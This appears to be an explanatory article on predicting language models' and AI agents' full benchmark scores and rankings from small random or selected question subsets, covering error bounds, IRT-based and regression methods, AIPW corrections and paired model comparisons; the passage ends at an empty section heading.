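# Predicting full-scale performance from a small subsample

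## What it means for a small sample to stand in for the whole

In the evaluation of computer systems, subsampling means running a system on a small part of its input and using the result to estimate how it would do on all of it. Pollsters do the same with voters. The *full input* might be all the questions in a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule) or all the queries that users will send to a deployed system. The small part is the *subsample*, which evaluators usually pick at random.

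The main reason to test on a small sample is cost. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each asking an AI agent (a language model that acts over many steps, reading files and running commands) to fix a real software fault. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that one pass through the benchmark costs $715 to $935 for three leading models. A team tuning an agent repeats the pass after every change, often dozens of times in a development cycle, and thirty passes would cost between $21,000 and $28,000. Running a tenth of the tasks cuts the bill to about a tenth. In *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026), random subsets of a 500-task benchmark used, on average, tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) in proportion to their number of tasks.

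How much a team can learn about the other 450 tasks from fifty depends on what it wants to predict. The simplest target is an average over items, such as the share of tasks the agent solves. Another is the output of an algorithm that processes the whole input at once, such as the quality of the groups a clustering algorithm forms from a million customers. In that case the items interact, and no customer has a score of its own. *Accelerating data-driven algorithm selection for combinatorial partitioning problems* calls predicting such a result from a subsample *size generalization*. A team may also want to predict an extreme, such as the slowest response or the one query in a million that triggers a dangerous action.

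### Averages

Suppose the full input has N items and the system scores 1 or 0 on each. Its true score, μ, is its mean score over all N items. The evaluator draws n items at random and computes their mean score, m. The *sampling error* is the difference between m and μ that comes from which items happened to be drawn.

Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 an inequality that limits how often this error is large. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, give the two-sided form, which for scores between 0 and 1 reads:

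P(|m − μ| > e) ≤ 2 exp(−2ne²)

The left side is the probability, over random draws, that the sample mean misses the true score by more than e. Setting the right side to 0.05 and solving for e gives the 95% margin, e = √(ln 40 / 2n), where ln 40 is about 3.69. With 100 items, e is 0.136, or 13.6 points, so a model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly could have a true score anywhere from about 56 to 84. A margin of 2 points requires 3.69 / (2 × 0.02²), or about 4,600 items. Because the margin is proportional to 1/√n, halving it takes four times as many items.

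Hoeffding's inequality is a proved guarantee that a subsample of a given size keeps the error below a given limit with a given probability. It requires only that the items are drawn at random and that scores fall within a known range. If scores run from a to b, the exponent in the inequality is −2ne²/(b − a)², where n is the number of items drawn and e is the error limit, so the number of items needed grows with the square of the range.

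Making so few assumptions gives a wide margin. Most evaluators instead use the normal approximation, which relies on the central limit theorem: the mean of many independent draws approximately follows a bell curve. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a yes/no score m on n items as √(m(1 − m)/n), and the 95% interval as m plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. At 50% accuracy, where yes/no scores vary most, 100 items give a margin of 9.8 points, and a margin of 2 points requires (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.02)² items, or about 2,400. At 90% accuracy, about 865 items are enough for a 2-point margin.

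With few items, confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) are too optimistic. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small evaluations of models with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. A model that gets every question right receives an interval of zero width, as if its true accuracy were known exactly. For small samples, Bowyer et al. recommend other intervals, including the Wilson score interval, which is just as easy to compute.

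Neither calculation so far uses N. An evaluator who never picks the same question twice is sampling without replacement, so each draw leaves fewer unseen items. *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (Bardenet and Maillard, 2013) restates Hoeffding's result that his bound still holds in this case, along with Robert Serfling's improvement, which replaces n in the exponent with n / (1 − (n − 1)/N). This changes almost nothing when n is 1% of N. As n approaches N, the error bound falls towards zero, as it should, since running every item gives the exact score.

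The normal approximation has a matching correction. If a very large population requires a sample of n items, a population of N requires n × N/(N + n). The food-safety guidance *Technical specifications on harmonised monitoring of antimicrobial resistance* uses this rule to set fair quotas for small countries, and multiplies a requirement of 170 samples by 0.746 when the population is 500. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, has 14,042 test questions, so the correction reduces the required sample from 2,400 items to about 2,050.

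Items needed for a 95% margin of a given size:

| Margin | Hoeffding | Normal approximation, 50% accuracy | The same, drawn from 14,042 items | The same, drawn from 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 185 | 97 | 96 | 81 |
| 5 points | 738 | 385 | 374 | 218 |
| 2 points | 4,612 | 2,401 | 2,051 | 414 |
| 1 point | 18,445 | 9,604 | 5,704 | 476 |

For margins of 5 points or more, the required sample size hardly changes between the second and third columns of figures, where N goes from infinity to 14,042. Many people find this hard to believe. In *A Sample/Population Size Activity*, Smith (2004) asked 30 statistics students whether a reliable estimate needs a sample of at least 10% of the population, and 16 thought it did. Smith then had them draw samples from populations of 400, 1,000 and 10,000 people, each 40% female. By the standard formula, a sample of 40 has a standard error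 of 7.4 points in the smallest population, where it is a 10% sample, and 7.7 points in the largest. A 10% sample of the largest population, which is 1,000 people, has a standard error of 1.5 points. After the exercise, 22 of the 30 students rejected the 10% rule outright.

Sampling error comes from a chance surplus of easy or hard items among the n sampled, and the size of that surplus depends on n. The population's size matters only because items already drawn can't be drawn again. Vrbik's *Finite Populations, and Choosing a Sample Size* gives the usual rule of thumb, which is to ignore the finite population correction when the sample is under 5% of the population. For *OmniCoT* (2026), a benchmark about panoramic images, human checkers examined 348 of the 20,560 question-and-answer pairs, or 1.7%. Without applying the correction, the paper reports that between 95.4% and 98.9% of all the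 answers are right.

By the same arithmetic, plain random sampling saves little on small benchmarks unless a large margin of error is acceptable. Agent benchmarks often have only dozens or hundreds of tasks, as *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) points out, and each task is costly. On a 500-task benchmark, a 2-point margin requires 414 tasks, which cuts the cost by only 17%. Running 50 tasks leaves a margin of about 13 points.

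The discussion so far treats the full benchmark as the whole population. Miller instead treats its questions as a sample from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions, because users care about the skill behind the score. On that view, the correction for the benchmark's finite size N no longer applies, and even a complete run of MMLU has a margin of error of about 0.8 points at 50% accuracy.

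### Level and ranking

A system's *level* is its score on the full input, and the *ranking* is the order of several systems by score. Evaluators often want to estimate both from one subsample. The selection procedure in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed benchmark for computer-use agents, looks for tasks that keep each agent's score close to its full score and preserve the agents' order. A subsample that predicts one well may not predict the other well. *PACE* (2026) uses a set of cheap questions to predict models' scores on four expensive agent benchmarks. Across 14 models, the average error was under 4%, but the predictions ordered a pair of models correctly only about 85% of the time.

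If a subsample puts every candidate's estimate within e of its true score, it will correctly rank any two candidates whose true scores differ by more than 2e. The better candidate's estimate is at least its true score minus e, and the other's is at most its true score plus e, so the better one still comes out ahead. With a smaller lead, the order can flip. For example, if the true scores are 71 and 68 and e is 2 points, the estimates may be 69 and 70. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a weaker result that holds whatever the size of the lead: the candidate with the best estimate has a true score within 2e of the highest true score. That may be enough for someone choosing a model to use, but it does not settle which model is better.

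The 2e rule covers the worst case, in which chance raises one candidate's score and lowers the other's. This is less common when the candidates answer the same questions, since the same questions tend to be hard for different models.

Comparing more candidates also takes more items, because each estimate is another chance for a large error. The probability that at least one of K estimates misses by more than e is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, or 2K exp(−2ne²). Solving for n at 95% confidence gives

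n ≥ ln(40K) / (2e²)

The number of items needed grows only logarithmically with K, the number of candidates. For a 2-point margin, one candidate needs about 4,600 items, ten need 7,500 and a hundred need 10,400, so each tenfold increase in K adds about 2,900. Narrowing the margin e increases the number much faster. With two models and 100 questions, e is 14.8 points, and the guarantee is enough to identify the better model only if that model leads by more than 29.6 points.

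The formula assumes that the candidates exist before anyone draws the sample. A team that adjusts its prompts until the score on 100 questions goes up has in effect compared many candidates on those questions, so the winner's score on them will overstate its performance on the full set.

### Representative samples

For the guarantees above, a sample is *representative* of a population if it is drawn at random from that population. This definition concerns how the sample is drawn, whereas in everyday speech a representative sample is one that resembles the whole. A random sample may still be unlucky and differ from the population, and the 5% in a 95% margin accounts for that. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David define a related term for the result of a draw, calling a sample ε-representative if every candidate's measured error on it is within ε of its true error. Hoeffding's inequality shows that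 a large enough random draw is very probably ε-representative.

A small subset can misrepresent the whole if its selection is biased. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that GPT-4o answered 85% of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of a subset of 336. The researchers chose the subset for an experiment with human participants and took equal numbers of questions from each band of the model's confidence, so low-confidence questions were overrepresented. Hoeffding's margin for a random subset of that size is 7.4 points, but the gap here was 22 points. A larger subset chosen the same way would have had a similar gap, because the error came from the selection method.

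A population can also change after the draw. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026) describes a sample of 100 questions, chosen by a procedure equivalent to random sampling when the benchmark had 7,634 questions in 37 sections. The finished version has 12,000 questions in 58 sections. It still includes all 100 questions, but they are not a random sample of the final set. The problem is worse in deployment, where users may begin to ask for things that nobody asked for when the sample was drawn.

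A subtler failure occurs when items come in groups. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several questions about it. Miller found that accounting for this raised the standard error on DROP from 0.44 points to 1.34. The 9,622 questions therefore provide about as much evidence of general reading skill as 1,000 independent questions would. This problem does not arise when an evaluator picks individual questions at random and wants to estimate only the score on DROP itself.

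### Sensitivity to individual points

Random selection is enough to make an average predictable, but it may not be enough for other quantities. This depends largely on a quantity's *sensitivity to individual points*, which is how much adding or removing one item can change the result.

An average of 0-to-1 scores has very low sensitivity. Changing or removing one score moves it by at most 1/n, so one question in a hundred can shift the result by at most one percentage point. Suppose a web service handles 1,000 requests, 999 of them within 2 seconds and one in 10 minutes. Removing the slow request lowers the average by about 0.6 seconds, but it lowers the maximum from 600 seconds to at most 2. A random sample of 100 requests will miss the slow one nine times out of ten, and a sample that misses it contains no evidence that it exists.

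Rankings can be sensitive to individual tasks even though they come from averages. If one model solves 351 of 500 tasks and another solves 350, dropping any one task changes each score by less than a fifth of a percentage point, but dropping one that only the leader solved produces a tie. Algorithms also differ in how much their outputs change when data is missing. The shortest route between two towns may depend on one bridge, and a map made from a random half of the roads will often lack it. The average road length in the same network would barely change without that bridge.

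Colin McDiarmid's inequality applies to any quantity computed from n independent draws that changes by at most c when one draw is replaced. The probability that the quantity lands more than e from its expected value is at most 2 exp(−2e²/(nc²)). For an average of values between 0 and 1, c is 1/n and the bound becomes Hoeffding's. If c stays the same as n grows, the bound weakens until it guarantees nothing.

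Low sensitivity only ensures that different subsamples of one size give similar answers. Those answers must also centre on the value for the full input. An average meets this second condition because the expected mean of a random sample equals the true mean at every sample size. An algorithm's output may drift as the input grows, so predicting it from a subsample requires proving, or at least testing, that the drift is small for that algorithm. The maximum meets neither condition, because a single item can determine it and a sample's maximum is usually below the true one and never above it. A sample of 4,600 queries is enough to estimate an average to within 2 points, but it has a 99.5% chance of containing no example of a failure that occurs once in a million queries. Forecasts of rare failures therefore need a further assumption about how the unseen cases relate to the seen ones.

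## Estimating a language model's benchmark score from 50 or 100 questions

A language model's plain average over 100 random questions can differ from its full benchmark score by about 10 points in either direction. Researchers have tried to get closer with the same number of questions by using results from *source models*, which have already run the whole benchmark. Public leaderboards store question-by-question results for hundreds of these models. The new model, which answers only a small subset, is the *target model*. The *estimation gap* is the absolute difference between the target model's predicted and true full scores.

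Papers on this subject usually report the average gap between estimated and actual scores over many target models, which is smaller than the 95% margin of error. If errors follow a bell curve, the average gap is about 0.8 standard errors and the 95% margin is 1.96, so an average gap of 2 points corresponds to a margin of about 5. With 100 random questions and a model that gets half of them right, the average gap is 4 points.

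### Anchor points and item response theory

*tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) estimated models' full scores on MMLU from 100 of its roughly 14,000 questions, with an average error of under 2 points. The data covered 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on the Hugging Face website. The method was built on three quarters of the models and tested on the rest.

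To choose the questions, they adapted an idea from Rajan Vivek and colleagues. If almost every source model gets questions A and B either both right or both wrong, asking a new model both adds little information. They represent each question as a list of ones and zeros showing which source models answered it correctly. A clustering algorithm sorts the questions into 100 groups with similar lists, and the question nearest the centre of each group is its *anchor point*. The target model answers only the anchors, and each answer counts in proportion to the size of its group, so an anchor for a group of 280 questions out of 14,000 has a weight of 2%.

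Lists with some 300 entries are hard to cluster well, and the patterns in them may change as new kinds of model appear. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore also tried *item response theory* (IRT), which test designers use for exams such as the SAT. It separates the difficulty of a question from the ability of whoever answers it. In their version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

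P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·θ + β))

Here θ is a short list of numbers measuring the model's abilities, α gives the weight of each ability in the question, and β is the question's difficulty. With a single ability, a model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with α = 1 and β = 0. If β rises to 2, the chance falls to 27%.

The source models' answers fix α and β for every question. Clustering then uses these few numbers in place of the long lists. Once the target model has answered the 100 anchors, the method finds the θ that makes those answers most likely and computes the chance of success on each of the 13,900 questions that the target never saw. The average of the real results and the predicted ones is an estimate of the full score. A refined version, GP-IRT, blends this estimate with the weighted average of the anchors. The share that goes to the anchors is

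λ = b² / (v + b²)

where b is the typical bias of the IRT predictions and v is the variance of the anchors' average. If the bias and the anchors' standard error are both 3 points, each estimate gets half the weight. With more questions v falls, and the real answers count for more.

The method also did well when the targets were the newest quarter of the models instead of a random quarter, but newer models do not necessarily outscore every source model. Maia Polo and colleagues warned that a rapid rise in capabilities could cause errors, and recommended updating the chosen questions with data from newer models. On 40 models specialised in fields such as code, biology or finance, anchors chosen using the lists of ones and zeros did worse, while anchors chosen using IRT lost little accuracy.

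### Eleven methods on nineteen benchmarks

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods for estimating a model's full benchmark score from only 50 questions. They used 18 language benchmarks and ImageNet, which tests photograph classification. Their appendix lists between 83 and 448 models with complete results for each benchmark. They repeated every experiment 100 times.

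The models were split into sources and targets in two ways. *Interpolation* used a random 75% of the models as sources and the other 25% as targets, so the two groups were similar. *Extrapolation* used the weakest half as sources and the strongest 30% as targets. Developers are extrapolating when they want to score a model that is better than its predecessors.

The simplest alternative to the plain average uses ridge regression, fitted to the source models, to predict a model's full score from its right or wrong answers to 50 randomly chosen questions. Ridge regression penalises large weights, which limits overfitting when there are few source models. The table gives the average estimation gap in points for this method and five others. The percentages are averages of the changes on the individual benchmarks, so they differ slightly from the ratios of the average gaps.

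| Method, with 50 questions | Gap, targets like the sources | Change from plain mean | Gap, targets stronger than the sources | Change from plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain mean | 4.8 | – | 4.6 | – |
| Random sample, ridge regression | 2.9 | −37% | 13.6 | +203% |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, ridge regression | 2.7 | −42% | 12.8 | +186% |
| Anchor points, weighted average | 4.9 | +4% | 5.6 | +22% |
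| GP-IRT | 3.3 | −30% | 4.7 | +5% |
| AIPW | 3.3 | −30% | 4.0 | −13% |

When the targets resemble the sources, a random sample with a regression beats GP-IRT, which uses carefully chosen questions. Searching through 10,000 random samples for the best one improves the result by only 0.2 points, so most of the gain comes from learning how subset scores relate to full scores rather than from the choice of questions. The regression is also much faster to fit, taking 0.02 seconds on ImageNet compared with 29 minutes for GP-IRT.

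Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method beats a plain mean of twice as many questions. This is not true of their averages for targets similar to the sources, where ridge regression on 50 questions had a gap of 2.9 points and the plain mean of 100 questions had a gap of 3.3. For stronger targets the conclusion holds on average, with a gap of 3.1 points for the plain mean of 100 questions and 4.0 for the best result with 50.

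Regression can underestimate a model that is much stronger than the source models. Suppose the source models' true scores average 40%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and chance adds an independent error with the same standard deviation to each model's subset score. Half of the variance in subset scores is then noise, so the predicted score rises by only half a point for each extra point on the subset. This is right for a model like the sources, because an unusually high subset score is partly luck. But if a new model's true score is 70% and it gets 70% on the subset, the regression predicts 40 + 0.5 × 30, or 55%.

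Adding questions did little to fix this. With 200 questions, the plain mean's gap for strong targets fell to 2.0 points, while the regression's was still 11.1. In the smaller collections, which have about 40 weak source models, a regression on 200 questions has to fit five times as many weights as it has examples. GP-IRT's gap was much closer to the plain mean's, probably because its blend keeps some weight on the target's own answers.

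Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar each target was to the sources, by how much more often two models were right or wrong on the same questions than their accuracies would produce by chance. The less similar the target, the larger the gap for every method except the plain mean. A model with an ordinary score is therefore also hard to predict if its pattern of right and wrong answers differs from those of the sources.

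### Correcting the sample mean

*Augmented inverse propensity weighting* (AIPW), which Zhang and colleagues adapted from other parts of statistics, was the only method in the study that beat the plain mean on average for stronger targets. It also uses the source models' answers, but to predict the target's result on each question. For each target, it fits a new ridge regression on the 50 sampled questions, with the source models' results on a question as inputs and the target's result as the output. The regression then predicts the target's result on all N questions.

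Let m be the target's mean score on the n sampled questions and μ its true score on all N. Let P_all be the mean prediction over the whole benchmark and P_sample the mean prediction over the sampled questions. P_all alone is a poor estimate if the predictions are poor, because it is off by μ − P_all. Nobody knows that error, but the sample provides an estimate of it, m − P_sample. Adding the estimated error to P_all gives

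estimate = P_all + (m − P_sample) = m + (P_all − P_sample)

The last form is the plain sample mean plus a correction for how easy or hard the sampled questions are. If the target gets 70 of 100 sampled questions right, and the regression predicts 72% for those questions but 65% for the whole benchmark, the sample was probably about 7 points too easy, and the corrected estimate is 63%. Zhang and colleagues write the same correction as (1 − n/N) times the mean prediction on unseen questions minus the mean prediction on sampled ones, with the subtraction done first. The correction shrinks to zero as the sample approaches the full benchmark.

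If the predictions are fixed before the random sample is drawn, the estimate averages μ however bad they are. P_sample equals P_all on average over all possible draws, so the correction averages zero. If every prediction is 10 points too low, both means drop by 10 points and their difference stays the same. If the regression predicts the same value for every question, the correction is zero and the plain mean remains. In practice, the method fits its regression on the same questions that it then corrects, which can introduce some bias, but this shrinks with sample size. Statisticians call an estimator *consistent* if it approaches the true value as the sample grows. The regression from 50 answers to a full score lacks this property, because nothing in it forces the prediction to agree with the target's own average.

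Good predictions reduce the random error. If ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual results, AIPW removes up to ρ²/(1 + n/N) of the variance of the plain mean, or about ρ² for a small sample from a large benchmark. The gap shrinks with the square root of the variance, so at a correlation of 0.5 AIPW can remove a quarter of the variance but only 13% of the gap. At a correlation of 0.7, it can remove 29% of the gap. Measured reductions were similar, at 30% for targets like the sources and 13% for stronger targets, where AIPW still beat the plain mean on 18 of the 19 benchmarks.

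With 200 questions the gains fell to 12% and 2%. A sample that size is a large part of the smaller benchmarks, one of which has only 277 items, so little remains to predict. AIPW is most useful on very large benchmarks. On ImageNet, which has 50,000 images, AIPW with 50 images had a smaller average gap than the plain mean with 100, after adjustment for each model's accuracy. For the models least like the sources, the plain mean of 100 images was still better.

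### Later methods and the stronger-model test

*Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced EssenceBench, a newer method that still relies on past results but searches harder for good subsets. It first drops near-duplicate questions, then runs a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts from random subsets, keeps those that best predict known models' full scores, combines them in pairs, makes small random changes and repeats. With 100 MMLU questions, the error was 1.8 points, compared with 2.3 for random subsets. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was 1.7 compared with 2.9. A raw average of 100 random answers is typically off by 4 or 5 points, so much of the random subsets' accuracy probably comes from the fitted curve that converts subset scores into full scores. The search selects subsets that suit models already on a leaderboard, and its objective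 doesn't account for accuracy on models beyond their range.

Earlier methods need every source model to have answered the same questions. In one shared archive of results, only 15% of possible model-benchmark pairs had been run, and 59% of model pairs had no benchmark in common. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*. Their method compares models by the similarity of their responses to similar questions, places each model as a point in an eight-dimensional space, and predicts a target model's score from the scores of its five nearest neighbours.

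This helps most when the target has answered very few questions. On 18 tasks from HELM, a large benchmark suite, the neighbours' estimate had an average error of 13.7 points with one question per task, against 29.2 for the target's own score. With eight questions per task, the target's own score was more accurate, with an error of 9.2 points against 10.9, and a blend of the two was best at 7.3. On a second suite, the neighbours' estimate was still more accurate than the target's own score at eight questions.

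In these tests, Helm and colleagues excluded all source models from the target's own developer. This is stricter than a random split, but it does not specifically test targets that are stronger than their sources. An average of five neighbours' scores cannot exceed the highest source score, so without the blend the method underrates any model that outscores all its sources. The method's proof also assumes that source and target models are drawn at random from the same population.

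Two other groups chose questions with little or no use of past results. Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Scales++*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o model rate every question from 0 to 5 on 16 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science. They then clustered the questions by these ratings to choose the subset. Their estimate combines a cluster-weighted average of the target's scores on the subset with regressions that use the ratings to predict which other questions the target would get right.

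A sample of about 70 questions, or 0.25% of the Open LLM Leaderboard, gave an average error of 3.2 points. A simple random sample of that size would give roughly 4 to 5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many academic fields, a 2% sample gave an error of 2.9 points. The ratings take 16 model calls per question, whereas tinyBenchmarks needs about 300 models to answer every question.

Scales++ does not use source models, so it avoids the problem of a target being stronger than them. Its weakness is that it assumes questions with similar ratings are about equally hard for the target. If that is false for a new model, the estimate will be biased, and there is no guaranteed limit on the bias because the questions are not a random sample.

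Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, used only the text of the questions and their reference answers. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A greedy algorithm then adds questions one at a time to make this sum as large as possible:

f(A) = Σᵢ maxⱼ wᵢⱼ

The sum runs over every question i in the full set, and wᵢⱼ is the similarity between question i and question j in the subset A. Each question contributes its similarity to the most similar question in A, so a subset scores well if it contains questions similar to those in every part of the benchmark.

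The experiment covered 61,498 questions from 35 benchmarks and 18 models, including GPT-5. With 80 questions, the estimated overall score was off by an average of 5.0% of its value, compared with 8.4% for random selection. With 200 questions, the average errors were 5.3% and 7.9%. Errors within single capabilities, such as coding or mathematics, were larger, at 14% of the score with 80 questions and 11% with 200. The overall error is smaller because overestimates in one capability offset underestimates in another.

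Yao and colleagues tuned one setting on 12 models and tested on the other six, rotating the groups without regard to strength, so this was not a test on stronger models either. They also found that the similarities between questions changed a great deal when they refitted the IRT question parameters on different groups of 12 models. On one benchmark, the similarities from different groups correlated at only 0.30. Getting stable IRT parameters evidently takes results from far more than 12 models, and new benchmarks rarely have that many.

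In *MINCE*, Das, Patwari and colleagues (2026) drew questions at random and studied only how many are enough. They took seven source models with complete results and simulated 10,000 random subsets at each candidate size. They recorded the largest error among the seven models for each subset, then took the 95th percentile of these errors at each size. They stopped enlarging the subset when another step reduced that percentile by less than 1 point. This gave 250 of the 541 questions in IFEval, a test of following instructions, 400 of 1,319 in GSM8K and 1,500 of 14,042 in MMLU. The simulated errors at these sizes were 4.5, 4.1 and 2.3 points.

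For a single model at 50% accuracy, the normal approximation with the finite population correction gives the same three figures to within a tenth of a point, without using any source models. The stopping rule also depends on the step size, which was 50 questions for IFEval and 500 for MMLU. With smaller steps, each gain would be smaller and the rule would stop sooner.

Das and colleagues then tested the fixed subsets on four larger or compressed models that they had not used to set the subset sizes. The average errors were between 0.7 and 1.6 points. All four models scored below the best source model on every benchmark, so this test also did not cover stronger models. That omission matters little here, because the estimate is a plain average over random questions and Hoeffding's inequality holds for a model of any strength.

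They also ran the published version of tinyBenchmarks on their seven source models. Its average error on MMLU was 5.3 points and its largest was 17, compared with 0.4 and 1.2 for their own subset. Their subset had 15 times as many questions, so a fairer comparison is with the average score on 100 random questions. At these models' accuracies, that would be off by 3 to 4 points on average, which is still less than tinyBenchmarks' error. Several of the seven models, such as Qwen3-8B, came out after the models tinyBenchmarks had learned from, but seven models are too few to show whether age, strength or something else caused the errors.

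### Random questions with a citation for chosen ones

Error figures for carefully selected questions are sometimes cited to justify random samples. Harada, Alba and Luque (2026), in *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models*, measured the accuracy, speed, memory use and energy use of six small models on a desktop processor. Running every benchmark question in every configuration would have taken about 200 days. For MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten answer options per question, they used 280 of the 12,032 questions, drawing 20 at random from each of 14 categories. To justify small samples, they cited the tinyBenchmarks finding that 100 carefully selected questions estimate MMLU scores with an average error of about 2%.

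That figure depends on the selected questions, on parameters fitted to some 300 source models and on the formula that combines them. Harada and colleagues used none of these. Their accuracy figures are plain averages over random questions, so the ordinary margin applies:

1.96 × √(0.25 / 280) ≈ 0.059

The margin of error is about 6 points either way for a model at 50% accuracy. The six models scored between 9.6% and 34.6%, where the margin is 3.5 to 5.6 points.

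The sample is still large enough for Harada and colleagues' purpose. They state that they did not aim at a fine ranking of models, and a gap such as 9.6% against 34.6% is far outside the 6-point margin. That is a 95% margin, while the 2% they cited is an average error, so the two are not directly comparable. At 50% accuracy, their 280 random questions have an average error of about 2.4 points, which is close to the cited figure because the sample is nearly three times as large as 100 questions. The citation would have misled them if they had also copied the number 100, since 100 random questions have an average error of 4 points.

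Taking 20 questions from every category causes a separate problem because the categories differ in size. MMLU-Pro has 1,351 mathematics questions (11.2% of the benchmark) and 381 history questions (3.2%), but a plain average over the 280 sampled questions gives each of the 14 categories a weight of 7.1%. The average therefore estimates the mean of the category scores, which is reasonable to report but differs from accuracy on all 12,032 questions.

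Mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering make up 39% of MMLU-Pro but 29% of the sample. If a model scores 20 points lower in those four subjects than in the rest, the plain average overstates its full score by about 2 points. One remedy is to sample in proportion to category size, with about 31 mathematics questions and 9 history questions. The other is to keep the 280 questions and weight each category's score by its share of the benchmark. At 50% accuracy, weighting widens the margin of error only from 5.9 to 6.2 points.

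## Ranking two close models on a small subset of questions

When a team chooses between two versions of a model late in development, the versions may score only a point or two apart, so a subset that estimates each score to within 2 points can rank them in the wrong order. Whether the ranking is correct depends on the error in the difference between the two scores. This error is usually smaller than the individual errors suggest, because both models answer the same questions and an unusually easy subset raises both scores.

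### The paired comparison

Suppose models A and B answer the same n random questions. Each question gets a value of +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. The mean of these values is A's score minus B's on the subset. If δ is the true gap and d is the share of questions on which exactly one model is right, the variance of a single value is d − δ².

Take two models 2 points apart that disagree in this way on 20% of questions, so that A alone is right on 11% and B alone on 9%. The variance is 0.20 − 0.0004, or about 0.20, and the standard error of the measured gap is √(0.20/n). For A to come out ahead 80% of the time, its true lead must be 0.84 standard errors, since 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. Solving for n gives

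n ≈ 0.71 × d / δ² = 0.71 × 0.20 / 0.0004 ≈ 350

With 10 questions, A, the better model, leads 41% of the time, B leads 30% and they tie 29%. If a coin flip settles the ties, A wins 55% of the time, which is close to chance.

The formula contains d because questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help show which is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares two ways of selecting video frames for a model on 200 questions. One method alone led to the right answer on 18 questions and the other alone on 17, so the remaining 165 questions had no effect on the comparison. The paper calculates that a test of this size would reliably detect only a gap of 8.3 points or more.

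For a fixed gap, ranking the models takes more questions when they disagree more often. If d rises from 20% to 40% and the gap stays at 2 points, A alone is right on 21% of questions and B alone on 19%. The extra disagreements split evenly between the models, so they add noise without increasing A's lead, and the number of questions needed doubles.

Random questions needed for the right order 80% of the time, with a significance test in the last column:

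| Questions on which exactly one model is right | 1-point gap | 2-point gap | 4-point gap | 2-point gap, significance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 708 | 176 | 44 | 1,954 |
| 20% | 1,416 | 353 | 88 | 3,917 |
| 40% | 2,833 | 708 | 176 | 7,841 |

The last column uses a stricter standard, with at most a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equal models and an 80% chance of detecting the true 2-point gap. This replaces 0.71 in the formula with 7.85, so it takes 11 times as many questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applied this standard to neighbouring models on an MMLU-Pro leaderboard. Two related models 1.73 points apart disagreed on 3% of questions, and separating them would take 778 questions. Another pair was 1.88 points apart but disagreed on 26%, so separating them would take 5,787. Ranking each pair correctly 80% of the time would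 take only about 70 and 520 questions, respectively.

Two close models typically disagree on about 20% of questions. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired variance is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is a model's accuracy. This is 0.21 at 70% accuracy and 0.25 at 50%. If the two models answered separate sets of random questions, their variances would add up to 2p(1 − p), so sharing the questions roughly halves the number needed. On 40 pairs of open models, Kotawala found that sharing questions reduced the number needed by a median factor of 2.15.

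### What a rank correlation hides

Researchers who shorten benchmarks often report *Kendall's τ* (tau), which measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when the rankings agree on the order of every pair of models, and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. Without ties, the share of pairs they agree on is (τ + 1)/2, so a τ of 0.80 means they agree on 90% of pairs.

Most pairs of models on a long leaderboard are far apart and easy to order, so a subset can have a high rank correlation with the full benchmark even if it can't order close models. Suppose the models' scores are spread evenly between 10% and 59%, roughly the range on MMLU-Pro. Only 8% of pairs are then within 2 points of each other. A subset that orders those pairs at random and all the others correctly still gets 96% of pairs right, which is a Kendall's τ of 0.92.

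*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) offers a 40-task "Lite" version of its benchmark that needs 17% of the runs of a full evaluation. Over 25 systems, the Lite ranking has a τ of 0.94 with the full ranking, which means about nine of the 300 pairs are in the wrong order. Those nine could include many of the 24 pairs of neighbours in the ranking. The Lite version is therefore good enough for a rough order, but it does not establish that the fifth-place system is better than the sixth.

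A subset can also rank models well without predicting their scores accurately. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* tests running a new agent only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. Tasks that nearly every agent solves, or nearly every agent fails, rarely distinguish one agent from another, so dropping them has little effect on the ranking. This rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Rankings were hardest to predict for agents with an unfamiliar *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and memory. In that test, the best selection method still had a rank correlation (τ) of 0.80, while the accuracy of the predicted scores fell sharply. A shift that lowers every agent's subset score by a similar amount makes the predicted scores less accurate but leaves the order intact.

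### The minimum detectable ability difference

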